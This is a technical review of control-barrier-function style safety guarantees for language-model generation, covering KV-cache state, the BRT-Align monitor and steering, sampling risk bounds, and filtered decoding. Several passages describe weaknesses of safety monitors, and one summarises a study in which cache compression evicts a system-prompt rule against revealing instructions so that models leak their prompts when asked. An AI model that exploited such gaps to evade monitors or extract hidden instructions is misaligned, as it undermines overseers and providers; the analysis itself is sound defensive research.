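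Trained looped models also look more like a flow. *Loop-μP* reports that the updates from all passes except the last point in broadly the same direction. The length of the final vector varies by a factor of at most 1.33 between models with different numbers of passes. But the paths to that final length differ, so extra passes don't simply follow the same curve in smaller steps. The last pass is another reason not to assume a smooth flow, since it moves the state in a different direction even though it uses the same weights as the others.

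Looping doesn't remove the step-size problem and can make it worse. If the block is one step of the 32-step rotation and the model runs it 320 times, the point ends at a radius of 4.6. Discs that grow by half a percent per layer were enough for a fixed depth, but they would grow without bound if the number of passes were unlimited, so the margin would then have to hold on every pass.

Designers can build stability into the block. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* cites two such designs from 2026. Prairie and colleagues use a matrix with negative eigenvalues to carry the state forward, and Godin controls contraction through an explicit step size. The step size matters because a negative eigenvalue guarantees decay only in continuous time. With an eigenvalue of −3, the exact solution shrinks the state to 5% of its size in one unit of time, but an Euler step of one multiplies the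 state by −2, doubling its size on every pass. Using a short enough step or the exact solution avoids this. A stable block draws the state towards a resting point that may depend on the prompt, so a safety proof would still have to show that the resting point and the path to it are safe for every prompt.

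## Whether the state can leave out the growing key-value cache

The number of token positions stays the same during a forward pass, so a depth barrier can work on a space of known size. Each new token adds a position, so a barrier for a whole reply has to either follow a growing state or use a smaller one and show that it leaves out nothing important.

### Why the cache is an exact state

Pakniyat proves that the cache and the incoming token together determine the next cache and the next scores. The proof first shows that appending a token does not change the rows for earlier positions at any layer. The token adds one row to the embeddings and leaves the others alone. Normalisation and the feed-forward network treat each row separately, and the causal mask gives later positions an attention score of minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. If a layer receives the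 same earlier rows as before, it therefore outputs the same values for them.

For the new position, each layer needs only the new token's own vector from the layer below and the stored keys and values of the earlier positions. If S is the cache and w the incoming token, then

S(next) = φ(S, w) and scores = η(S, w).

The function φ appends the new keys and values to the cache, and η gives the scores for the token that follows w.

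*A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the cache as the product of the number of layers, the number of heads, the number of tokens, and the combined width of a key and a value. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128, so each token adds 32 × 8 × 256 = 65,536 numbers. At 8,192 tokens the cache holds about 537 million numbers, or 1.07 gigabytes at two bytes each.

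A barrier function h on this space takes 537 million inputs. The next token adds 65,536 numbers to the state, so h is not defined on the new state. The stepwise condition compares h at the next state with h at the current state, so it cannot be stated for a single function on a space of fixed dimension.

The text is a far more compact record, but it no longer determines the cache once software edits the activations.

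### What a single vector leaves out

BarrierSteer replaces the cache with one hidden vector at the newest token. In exact arithmetic, this almost never gives the same state to two texts that continue differently. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost all weights, different texts give different final vectors at the last token. The proof uses the same argument about analytic functions that Silvestre and colleagues used for their depth barrier, applied to the squared distance between the vectors of two texts. It also shows that gradient descent does not lead to the weights where this fails.

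The argument failed for the depth barrier because there were infinitely many states. Here the number of texts up to the length limit is finite, and the union of finitely many sets of volume zero also has volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.129 apart at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last.

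Under greedy decoding, there is therefore a rule that takes each vector to the next by recovering the text the vector came from and running the model on it. But the rule covers only isolated points, one for each text, and neighbouring points can belong to texts that continue in unrelated ways. An edited vector will generally match no text. The recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues provide also needs the vectors at every position, so the state it requires still grows with the text.

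Vectors that are close at one token can be far apart at the next, as a small example shows. The text starts with A, which stands for 1, or B, which stands for −1, followed by the tokens "x" and "?". In a model with one attention layer, "x" has its own value of 1 and attends to the first token with a weight of 0.001, so its vector is 1.001 after A and 0.999 after B. The "?" has no value of its own and attends to the first token with a weight of 0.99, so its vector is 0.99 after A and −0.99 after B. The model answers "yes" if the vector at "?" is positive and "no" if it is negative.

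The gap between the two histories' vectors grows from 0.002 to 1.98 in one token, so a smooth rule for the next vector would have to stretch distances by a factor of 990. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, 1.001 and 0.999 both round to 1, so the two histories share a vector. Editing the vector at x doesn't help either, because the model reads the first token's cache entry when it processes "?".

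Something similar happens in real models. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a long sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They prove that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. At low precision, the vectors become indistinguishable to the model. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300.

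### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, start from the exact state. They write generation as a rule that takes the cache and a token to the next cache, note that the state grows, and call it impractical for safety analysis. Their method, BRT-Align, uses z(t) instead, the layer-20 vector of the newest token. They also assume greedy decoding, which gives them

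z(t+1) = f(z(t)).

They accurately describe z as a "partially observable abstraction", but treat it as a complete state in the equation. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but does not restore the cache information missing from z.

#### The value function

BRT stands for backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system will reach a failure. A failure here is offensive text. A RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets gives the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the margin ℓ is 0.5 minus that probability. The value function V is the lowest margin from now until the end of the reply:

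V(z(t)) = min of ℓ(t), ℓ(t+1), …, ℓ(T).

If V is zero or negative, the reply will become offensive unless something intervenes. (The paper's formal definition of the tube asks for more, namely that the reply fails whatever edits the software makes, but the V that Karnik and Bansal train assumes no edits.)

An exact V would be a barrier function for the unedited model, because the minimum runs over fewer tokens as the reply goes on, so V can't fall. It would also avoid the usual problem with classifiers, because a text is safe under V only if its continuation is safe as well. Under greedy decoding, the software could compute V exactly by generating the whole reply and scoring it after every token. A learned V is meant to estimate the result from one vector, without generating the reply.

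Karnik and Bansal train a small neural network for V in two ways. Sample-BRT-Align labels every vector in a reply with the margin of the finished reply. RL-BRT-Align works backwards from the end, using

V(t) = 0.01·ℓ(t) + 0.99·min(ℓ(t), V(t+1)).

If the margins of a three-token reply are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, the V values are about −0.189, −0.195 and −0.2, so the warning comes at the first token. But the effect of the 1% weight on the present margin accumulates with each token. If the margin stays at 0.4 and then drops to −0.2, V is just below zero 40 tokens before the drop but positive 41 tokens before it, even though the failure is certain. For long replies, this V would not be a barrier function even if the network learned it perfectly.

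#### The monitor

The monitor raises an alarm when V is zero or negative. On Llama-2-7B, RL-BRT-Align caught 98.5% of offensive replies and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones. Sample-BRT-Align caught 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Neither older method worked as a monitor, because SaP raised an alarm for nearly every reply and RE-Control, which also learns a value function, raised one for almost none.

This is a good result for a monitor that reads one vector, but it is far from a certificate, since the learned V missed 1.5% of the offensive replies. False alarms would also be common. Llama-2-7B gave offensive replies to 14% of prompts from BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the training prompts. At that rate, about 60% of RL-BRT-Align's alarms would be false.

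Karnik and Bansal say that RL-BRT-Align anticipates harmful text by 7 to 10 tokens on average. The figures they report are the average positions of the first flagged token, which fall between 7 and 12 across the five models. They count these positions from the start of the reply, so the figures don't show how many tokens before the offensive words the first flag came.

#### The steering

When V is at or below a threshold α, the software draws random edits from a ball of radius R and adds to the vector the one that gives the highest V. Above the threshold, it leaves the vector unchanged. The middle columns of this table give the share of offensive unsteered replies that became inoffensive with steering. The last column gives the share of inoffensive replies across all prompts, without steering and with RL-BRT-Align.

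| Model | SaP | RE-Control | Sample-BRT-Align | RL-BRT-Align | All prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 92.0% → 96.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% | 90.1% → 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 92.5% → 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% | 96.1% → 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% | 98.1% → 98.3% |

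The last column is the fairer test, because any method that changes the text looks better than it is when only the originally offensive replies are counted. On gpt-oss-20b, SaP and RE-Control each repaired about 40% of the offensive replies, yet the share of inoffensive replies over all prompts was 98.0%, slightly lower than without steering. They apparently made about as many inoffensive replies offensive. RL-BRT-Align improves the overall share on every model, though by only 0.2 points on gpt-oss-20b.

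The same classifier labelled the training data and scored these results. Karnik and Bansal also chose α and R using the BeaverTails test set, which is part of the evaluation. Some of the steered text is inoffensive because it is nonsense. For example, Llama-2-7B generated a question about how you would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

The edits are also much larger than the paper's phrase "minimally perturbs" suggests, because the rule searches the ball for the highest V rather than for the smallest edit that works. In a space with 1,536 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a uniformly random edit has a length of almost exactly R. For Qwen2-1.5B, R is 100, while the longest layer-20 vector Karnik and Bansal measured has a length of 80, so the edit is longer than the vector it corrects. V was trained only on unedited vectors, so its training data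 doesn't cover what the model does after a change of that size.

The steering equation, z(t+1) = f(z(t) + u(t)), has the same flaw as the motion that BarrierSteer assumes, because an edit at layer 20 can affect the next layer-20 vector only through the choice of token. The edit also changes the keys and values above layer 20, which remain in the cache. Because the software draws its candidates at random, two runs with the same prompt and text can end up with different caches, so neither the text nor z is a state after an edit.

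### One barrier function for each length

The growth of the cache is less of an obstacle to the theorem than it looks. Let hₙ be a function on caches of n tokens, and require

hₙ₊₁(φ(S, w)) ≥ (1 − γ)·hₙ(S)

for every safe cache S and every token w that the system may add. After k tokens the margin is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, exactly as before. The proof only compares numbers, so it doesn't matter that the caches belong to different spaces.

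A classifier that accepts inputs of any length supplies a function for every cache length, so nobody has to design thousands of them by hand. Miyaoka and Inoue already use such a classifier for texts, up to its length limit. The difficulty is proving that the condition holds for every cache at every length.

The condition is easy to check during generation if some function g scores each position's cache entries and h is the lowest score so far. Old entries never change, so the software only has to store the lowest score. If that score is 0.4 and γ is 0.5, the next position must score at least 0.2. However, h can never rise, so if one position in a pasted document has a negative score, the conversation counts as unsafe from then on.

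#### Padding the cache

Padding gives the state a fixed size by reserving room for the longest allowed text. The state must also include the current length, so that the model can mask the empty places. If they were only filled with zeros, each zero key would still get an attention score of 0, which softmax turns into a positive weight. For example, if one real token has a score of 2 and the other 8,191 places are empty, the real token gets about 0.09% of the attention. Since the padded function needs the current length, it is equivalent to the family hₙ.

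Padding also makes a learned barrier very large. The first layer of BRT-Align's network for V has 16,384 units, so that layer alone would need 8.8 trillion weights to take a padded Llama 3 cache as input.

### Barriers for systems with memory

Control theorists have already studied states that contain a history. In *Control Barrier Functionals* (2022), Kiss, Molnar and colleagues study systems whose rate of change depends on the past, such as traffic in which drivers react after a delay. The state is the whole path over the last τ seconds. A functional H turns that path into one number, and the system is safe while H ≥ 0. They prove that if a sufficiently regular controller keeps dH/dt ≥ −αH, a system that starts with a safe history stays safe.

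The past contributes to dH/dt even though the controller can no longer change it. For example, if H is the average of a quantity x over the last τ seconds, then

dH/dt = (x(t) − x(t−τ))/τ.

H can fall simply because a high value leaves the window. The controller can only influence the value that enters.

This resembles editing a language model at the newest position while the older cache entries stay fixed. On the token clock, the theory isn't strictly needed. If the next step depends on the last W steps, a longer state can include all W of them, and the ordinary stepwise theorem applies. Full attention also has no fixed window, since each token can attend to every earlier one. The theory is still useful as a warning that a margin can shrink because of what drops out of the system's memory.

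### How much a fixed-size summary can keep

A summary state is a vector of fixed size that stands in for the cache. If its predictions have a known maximum error, a barrier can allow for that error with a larger margin. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, show that no such summary can work for attention in general. An algorithm that approximates the attention output within a fixed percentage at every step, with a probability of at least 90%, needs memory of the order of

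d · min(n, e^d) bits,

where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of a key. With d = 128, e^d is about 10^55, so the memory has to grow in proportion to the text.

The proof uses attention to store and look up bits. Alice has a table of n × d bits and feeds each row to the algorithm as the value vector of one token. The tokens' keys are nearly at right angles to one another. She then sends Bob the algorithm's memory. To read row i, Bob submits a large multiple of key i as a query. With 1,000 tokens and the multiple from the proof, row i gets about 99.9% of the attention, so Bob can read its bits from the output. Since he can do this for any row, the memory must have room for the whole table.

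This result gives a worst-case growth rate, not a minimum size for a particular model. For 1,000 tokens, the lemma in the proof needs keys more than 660 numbers wide, even at its loosest tolerance. A trained model may also never produce the keys and values that cause the worst case. Haris and Onak suggest compression that adapts to the structure of the data. But a barrier proof has to cover every text a user might type, so compressing typical text well is not enough.

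A safety argument may need less than the full attention output. It only has to predict how the margin h will change, and a small summary could do that for some choices of h. For example, if h is the lowest score so far, a single number records it exactly. But that number doesn't predict the score of the next entry, which a proof also needs.

#### Models with fixed memory

A model can also have a fixed-size state by design. With sliding-window attention in every layer, each token reads only the last W positions, so the software can discard older entries without changing the model's later outputs. For the dimensions of Llama 3 8B and W = 1,024, the exact state has at most 67 million numbers. Recurrent layers instead keep a fixed-size block of numbers, but the state still grows in a model such as Kimi-Linear-48B, where only some layers are recurrent.

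An ordinary barrier function on a fixed space is possible in principle for these models. Haris and Onak prove that the models can't reproduce full attention on every input, but this limit doesn't rule out a barrier proof, which is about what the model actually does, including what it forgets. Finding a barrier function for 67 million variables would be hard, and the proof would have to show that the model stays safe after it has forgotten the start of the conversation.

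### Truncation and eviction

Pakniyat proves that the cache is an exact state when the software appends a token. Dropping old tokens is a different operation, and software can do it in two ways that lead to different states.

One way to leave the cache out of the state is to cut the text to the last T tokens and run the model again. In GPT-2, this replaces the whole cache, because every remaining token moves one place to the left and gets a new position vector. The text window is then a complete state, and the dropped token has no further influence.

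The other way is to delete the old cache entries and keep the rest. The remaining entries still carry traces of the deleted tokens, because the model computed them while those tokens were present. Krishnamurthy remarks that information from tokens outside the window survives in this way, which is true only if the software keeps the remaining entries instead of recomputing them from the window. In a model with 32 layers and a window of 1,024, such traces can come from up to 32 × 1,023 = 32,736 tokens back. Two runs with the same visible window can therefore behave differently, so the state has to be the remaining cache.

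In either case, the barrier condition has to cover the removal as well as the new token. If h is the lowest-score function, deleting an entry can never reduce its value, so h stays nonnegative even if the deleted entry held the instruction that kept the model safe. To detect this loss, h has to measure whether the protection is still present as well as whether anything harmful is.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh et al., 2025) shows that this loss happens in practice. Providers delete, or evict, part of the cache to save memory and time. Chen and colleagues tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They gave the models a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) containing a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a directive about how to answer. They compressed only the cache for this prompt, then asked the model to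 reveal the prompt.

When the defence came first, the models still followed the directive well at high compression, but they soon began to leak it. Most of the methods kept more of the directive's cache entries than of the defence's. Putting the defence last protected it better, but the models then followed the directive less well. Leakage was low with little compression, rose at moderate compression, and fell again at very high compression because the model had by then lost the text it was supposed to hide. Testing only the lowest and highest compression levels would therefore have missed the leakage.

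The defence instruction stayed in the text throughout, so a monitor that reads the conversation would have found it, and a barrier with the text as its state would have given the same margin before and after compression. Because the compression happened before the reply began, it could violate the requirement that the starting state be safe. The software would have to check that requirement on the compressed cache.

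Chen and colleagues propose two changes. One evicts entries more evenly across instructions. The other never evicts the entries for chosen words of the prompt. The second change reduced leakage at the same overall compression, with hardly any loss on the directive. It also keeps part of the state constant, so a barrier proof can rely on those entries at every step. K-Norm, one of the five methods, removed entries from both instructions at nearly the same rate, but the model still leaked because the method discarded the wrong ones.

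## What random sampling of tokens does to a guarantee

When tokens are sampled, the full key-value cache and the newest token determine only the probabilities for the next token. Karnik and Bansal assumed greedy decoding for BRT-Align, but chatbots usually sample.

Under greedy decoding, the two-layer model with three tokens described earlier provably never writes a c or two b's in a row. After "ab" the final scores are 0 for a, −0.5 for b and −3 for c, so the model picks a, the only safe token. If the software instead samples at temperature 1, with the same weights and safe set, the probabilities are 60%, 37% and 3%, so the next token makes the text unsafe 40% of the time. Starting from "aa", about 95% of sampled runs become unsafe within ten tokens.

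### Certainty requires probabilities of exactly zero

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, and lowering the temperature never makes any of them zero. At temperature 0.1, the toy model still goes wrong after "ab" 0.7% of the time. (On a real computer, a score about 100 below the top one does round to zero, but nobody designs that as a safeguard.)

A set of safe texts is forward invariant with certainty only if every possible next token leads to another text in the set. With plain softmax sampling, every token has nonzero probability, so an invariant set that contains the prompt must also contain every continuation of it, up to the length limit. If the set leaves out one harmful continuation, the guarantee fails. Soatto and colleagues similarly conclude that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, "albeit with small probability".

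Two common sampling rules do set some probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p = 0.3, it keeps only one token whenever the top token has at least 30% probability. In the toy model this happens after every safe text, so nucleus sampling at 0.3 matches greedy decoding and the original proof holds. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps b as a possible next token after "ab", so the proof fails.

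Both rules select tokens by probability, so they exclude a harmful token only if it is unlikely enough. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful replies that survive top-k sampling. They treat the possible replies to a prompt as a tree whose branches are tokens with known probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that reply. Adding the probabilities of the harmful replies found so far gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful reply, even if the search is incomplete.

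To find harmful paths quickly, the search compares the model's internal vectors on harmful and harmless replies and explores branches that point in the harmful direction. This heuristic may miss harmful paths, but the lower bound remains valid. The table gives results for two prompts that ask for the ingredients of an explosive, with k = 10 and 1,000 generated tokens per method. A reply counts as harmful if it contains one of three chemical names.

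| Model and prompt | Temperature | Proven lower bound | Upper bound from sampling (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, openly harmful | 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, openly harmful | 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Phi-4, said to be for peaceful use | 0.2 | 0 | 26.4% |
| Phi-4, said to be for peaceful use | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |

Ordinary sampling produced no harmful reply in any of these runs, but any positive lower bound on the probability of one still means that safety is not certain for that prompt and sampling rule. One of the harmful paths started with the odd token "IAA", which had a low probability but was consistently among the top ten.

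The two bounds are far apart. If none of n sampled replies is harmful, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), so getting it below one in a million would take about 3.7 million replies to a single prompt.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that from every safe text, the next token makes the text unsafe with probability at most q. Then the chance that the text becomes unsafe within T tokens is at most

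1 − (1 − q)^T.

The draws don't need to be independent, because q limits the chance of leaving the safe set at the next token after every possible safe history. If q is 1 in 10,000, the chance of leaving the safe set at some point is at most about 9.5% over 1,000 tokens and 63% over 10,000. To keep that chance below one in a million for a 1,000-token reply, q would have to be about one in a billion.

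If generation never stopped, plain softmax sampling would eventually produce every harmful sentence, because a fixed context window allows only finitely many inputs and each token's probability has a minimum above zero across all of them. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about robots, which random disturbances with no upper limit will eventually push out of any bounded safe set. A probabilistic guarantee therefore usually covers a fixed number of steps.

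A token filter like Miyaoka and Inoue's avoids this accumulation. Without one, the barrier theorem has to bound the risk over the whole reply.

### A barrier for the average

Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas gave barrier certificates for random systems in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) and later treated them alongside the worst-case version in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. For text, the theorem needs a function B with three properties:

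1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 on every unsafe text.
3. From any safe text, the average of B over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is no higher than the present value of B.

The chance that the text ever becomes unsafe is then at most B at the start.

We can see why by following many runs from the same prompt and freezing B in each run when its text becomes unsafe. By the third property, the average of B over all runs never rises above its starting value. B is at least 1 in every unsafe run and at least 0 in the others, so the fraction of unsafe runs can't exceed this average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale, and the bound is a case of Ville's inequality.

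Suppose a text can be calm, tense, unsafe or finished. After each token, a calm text has a 90% chance of staying calm, a 9% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of becoming tense. A tense text has a 50% chance of becoming calm, a 40% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of becoming unsafe. Let B be 0.011 for calm, 0.11 for tense, 1 for unsafe and 0 for finished. From a calm text, the average next value of B is 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.011, the same as before. From a tense text, it is 0.5 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1055, which is below 0.11. Because B does not rise on average from either state, a reply that starts calm becomes unsafe with probability at most 1.1%, however long it runs. The exact probability is about 1.05%.

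#### Allowing the average to rise

It's often hard to find a B whose average never rises. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) traces how researchers relaxed this condition for a finite number of steps. If the average may rise by at most c per step, the chance of becoming unsafe within T steps is at most

B(start) + cT.

The proof adds the remaining allowance, c(T − t), to B at step t. This allowance shrinks by c at each step, which cancels the permitted rise in B. With B(start) = 0.01, c = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.02.

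According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most barrier certificates for random systems rest on conditions of this kind. A yes-or-no classifier, with B equal to 0 for safe texts and 1 for unsafe ones, also meets these conditions. Then c is the per-token risk q, and the bound is qT, or 10% in the earlier example instead of 9.5%. A better B gives a tighter bound by assigning higher values to texts that are still safe but likely to become unsafe.

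#### The usual stepwise condition becomes much weaker

Cosner and colleagues keep the familiar barrier function h and require the stepwise condition only on average. In its simplest form, the average of h(next) must be at least (1 − γ)h(now). If h is never above M, the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

1 − (1 − γ)^K · h(start)/M.

Without randomness, any γ up to 1 gives a complete guarantee. If tokens are sampled and the condition holds only on average, γ = 0.3 gives almost no guarantee. Even from the safest possible start, the upper bound on the probability of becoming unsafe reaches 97% after ten tokens. The bound is this weak because the condition allows a large risk at each token. Suppose h is 1 now, and the next token has a just over 70% chance of leaving it at 1 and otherwise takes it slightly below zero. The average is still 0.7, so the condition holds, yet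 nearly 30% of the draws are unsafe. To get the bound down to 9.5% over 1,000 tokens, γ would have to be 0.0001.

Controllers can also be designed to keep a system safe for a finite number of steps with a prescribed probability, as Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) did in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*. They tested theirs on a four-legged robot.

A language model has an advantage over a robot here because it gives the exact probability of every next token. For any one text, software can compute the average of B after the next token by scoring each token in the vocabulary. But the theorem requires the condition to hold at every safe text the model might reach.

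### A safe vector and an unsafe token

On the depth clock, a forward pass ends with a vector that fixes a probability distribution. The token is then drawn at random from that distribution, a step the clock doesn't include. For greedy decoding, the certificate across both clocks only required the top-scoring token to be allowed. With sampling, the condition on the last layer must instead require the total probability of all disallowed tokens to be small.

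Random sampling can require a much larger margin than greedy decoding. Suppose one allowed token leads each of the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary by a score of g, and all the others are disallowed. Greedy decoding picks the allowed token for any positive g. To keep the probability of sampling a disallowed token below 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1, g has to be about 20.

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) proves a guarantee on the depth clock and tests the effect on the text. Its method works like the layer-by-layer controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe. A linear classifier (a probe) estimates a feature of the text, such as its toxicity, and the method keeps that estimate within a chosen range. A short formula gives the smallest edit exactly, so the edited vector always meets the constraint at that layer. The experiments confirmed this for toxicity, negative sentiment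 and the choice between English and Spanish.

*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, the 2024 version of the paper, by Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, describes in its abstract an intervention "guaranteed (in-probability)" to steer away from undesired meanings. The current version makes a guarantee only about where the activations end up. A lemma in its appendix shows that the guarantee also covers the output if the probe's estimate equals the score of the model's eventual output for every possible activation. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice.

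Random sampling makes the condition even harder to meet. The same activation can lead to a toxic token in one draw and a harmless one in the next, and no function of the activation can equal both scores. A probe could at best predict the average score or the probability of a toxic result. The experiments used nucleus sampling with p = 0.3, which often leaves only one token to choose from, so the problem is probably worse when sampling is less restrictive.

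Tightening the allowed range steadily reduced toxic and negative text, but even the most extreme settings did not eliminate it. The probes were only about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment, so the results don't show how much of the remaining text was due to random sampling and how much to a wrong safe set. Steering from English to Spanish worked almost perfectly on familiar kinds of text, but on computer code a language classifier gave Gemma's steered output an average probability of only 29% of being Spanish.

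### "Almost surely" safe generation

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim about text. It treats each token as an action chosen by a policy and adds a safety budget to the state. A cost model can assign a cost to any token, and the software subtracts that cost from the budget. Once the budget runs out, the penalty is infinite.

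A policy with any positive chance of exhausting the budget has an infinite expected cost, so an optimal policy with a finite expected cost has zero chance of exhausting it. Ji and colleagues' argument therefore proves safety "almost surely", which in probability theory means with a probability of exactly one, although they describe it as safety "with a probability approaching one".

The theorem is consistent with softmax making every token possible, because the optimal policy can give dangerous tokens a probability of zero. But the theorem assumes that a policy with finite cost exists, and it applies only to a policy that solves the problem exactly. It doesn't show how close an approximate solution comes.

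The practical method, InferenceGuard, is approximate. It samples several blocks of tokens from the original model and keeps the best ones, using either the cost model or a trained critic that predicts whether the reply will stay within the budget. It also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unsafe reply carries an expected penalty of only 0.1, which a small gain in helpfulness could outweigh.

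In tests on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of replies stayed within the budget, so nearly 9% were unsafe by the method's own standard. Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, stayed within the budget in 100% of replies. If that result covers all 3,400 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval still includes failure rates of up to about 0.1% on similar prompts.

### Filtering by the chance of a safe ending

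The exact probability that a reply ends badly is itself a barrier function in expectation. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses its complement, V, the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the original model continues from the current text. V is a martingale because its average over the model's next token equals its current value.

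Einbinder and colleagues' filter removes every token that would take V below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and lead to V = 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. Before filtering, the chance of a safe reply is 92.7%. With c = 0.9, the filter removes the third token, and the chance rises to 97.9% even if the software never filters again. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if filtering continues, every text the software reaches has a probability of at least c of ending safely.

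This bound doesn't get worse with length, because V already includes the risk from all later tokens. The filter also avoids rejecting every possible next token, which a filter based on a classifier can do. By the martingale property, if V is at least c now, its average over the possible next tokens is also at least c, so at least one token must pass. Some token therefore always passes if the prompt has V ≥ c, so the paper doesn't need its separate assumption that one does.

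Einbinder and colleagues use Ville's inequality to bound unnecessary interventions rather than harm. For a prompt with a probability p of a safe reply, the share of safe replies that the filter would interrupt is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.99, the upper limit on unnecessary interventions is 9.1% at c = 0.9 and 100% at c = 0.99, so the limit is not useful when the safety threshold is strict.

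These guarantees require the true V. In practice, a small neural network estimates V from a hidden vector, and the estimates need not form a martingale. Calibration on held-out safe replies restores the limit on unnecessary interventions, but not the guaranteed minimum chance of a safe ending. The software also draws only a limited number of candidates, and if none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

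The filter raised the share of harmless replies from 84% to 93.5% on the HH-RLHF dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails, so 6.5% to 7.5% of replies remained harmful. The settings also allowed the filter to interrupt 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies on the three datasets, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the training data and judged the results.

### Guarantees from a sample of replies

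Some newer methods use test data to bound the failure rate of the finished system, without defining a state or a clock. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over the sample of data used to calculate the limit. With δ = 0.05, up to one calibration in twenty may give a limit that is too low. The limit is a separate number, for example a 2% failure rate, and it can be high even when δ is low.

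This kind of bound is easier to obtain than a barrier because it doesn't require a condition to hold at every text. It is also weaker because it covers only the average risk for prompts like those in the sample. A barrier B gives a separate bound for each starting text, so even a rare prompt would get a high bound if it almost always led to harm.

The methods above also rely on a classifier or another model to decide which texts are unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of such a judge. The bound holds with a chosen confidence over the random sample of labelled prompts and replies. If the judge labels at most 2% of replies unsafe and is wrong on at most 1%, then at most 3% are truly unsafe.

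Both figures have to refer to the same prompts and the same generator. A filter that selects judge-approved replies changes the generator, and it may favour the texts the judge gets wrong. The judge's error rate then has to be certified again on the filtered replies.

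## Prompts, user turns and tool outputs: starting points, inputs or disturbances

When a model samples its own tokens, the software computes the probability of each one, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a given message or that a web page will contain a given sentence. Some of the people who write such text want the model to misbehave. A barrier theorem can treat this text as a starting point, an input or a disturbance, and the choice changes what has to be proved.

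### One prompt, three roles

| Clock | Role of the prompt | What a proof has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth clock | Part of the starting state of every pass | The pass starts inside the safe set |
| Token clock | The starting text | The text is safe at the start, and each new token keeps it safe |
| Turn clock | An input at each step | Every message the user may send leads from a safe conversation to another safe one |

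The depth clock is the simplest case, because the user can't interfere once a pass has begun.

When time is counted in tokens, the first prompt is the text at time zero, but a second message arrives during the run. One could treat the longer text as the start of a new run. But even if the first reply ends in a safe state, the new run may not start in one, because the user's message has been added.

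The turn clock avoids this restart. Each step is a message and the whole reply to it, and the state is the conversation so far. The function h has to score the entire reply, since a reply that gives dangerous instructions and ends with an apology is still dangerous. The difficulty now lies in the inputs rather than the starting state, because the condition has to hold for every message.

#### A prompt that comes before the state

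Pakniyat objects that Bhargava and colleagues mix two of these roles in their paper on reachability, which studies which outputs a prompt can produce. They define the control input as a token that the software appends to the present text. But in their experiments, they put the prompt in front of the present text, which is a passage from Wikipedia.

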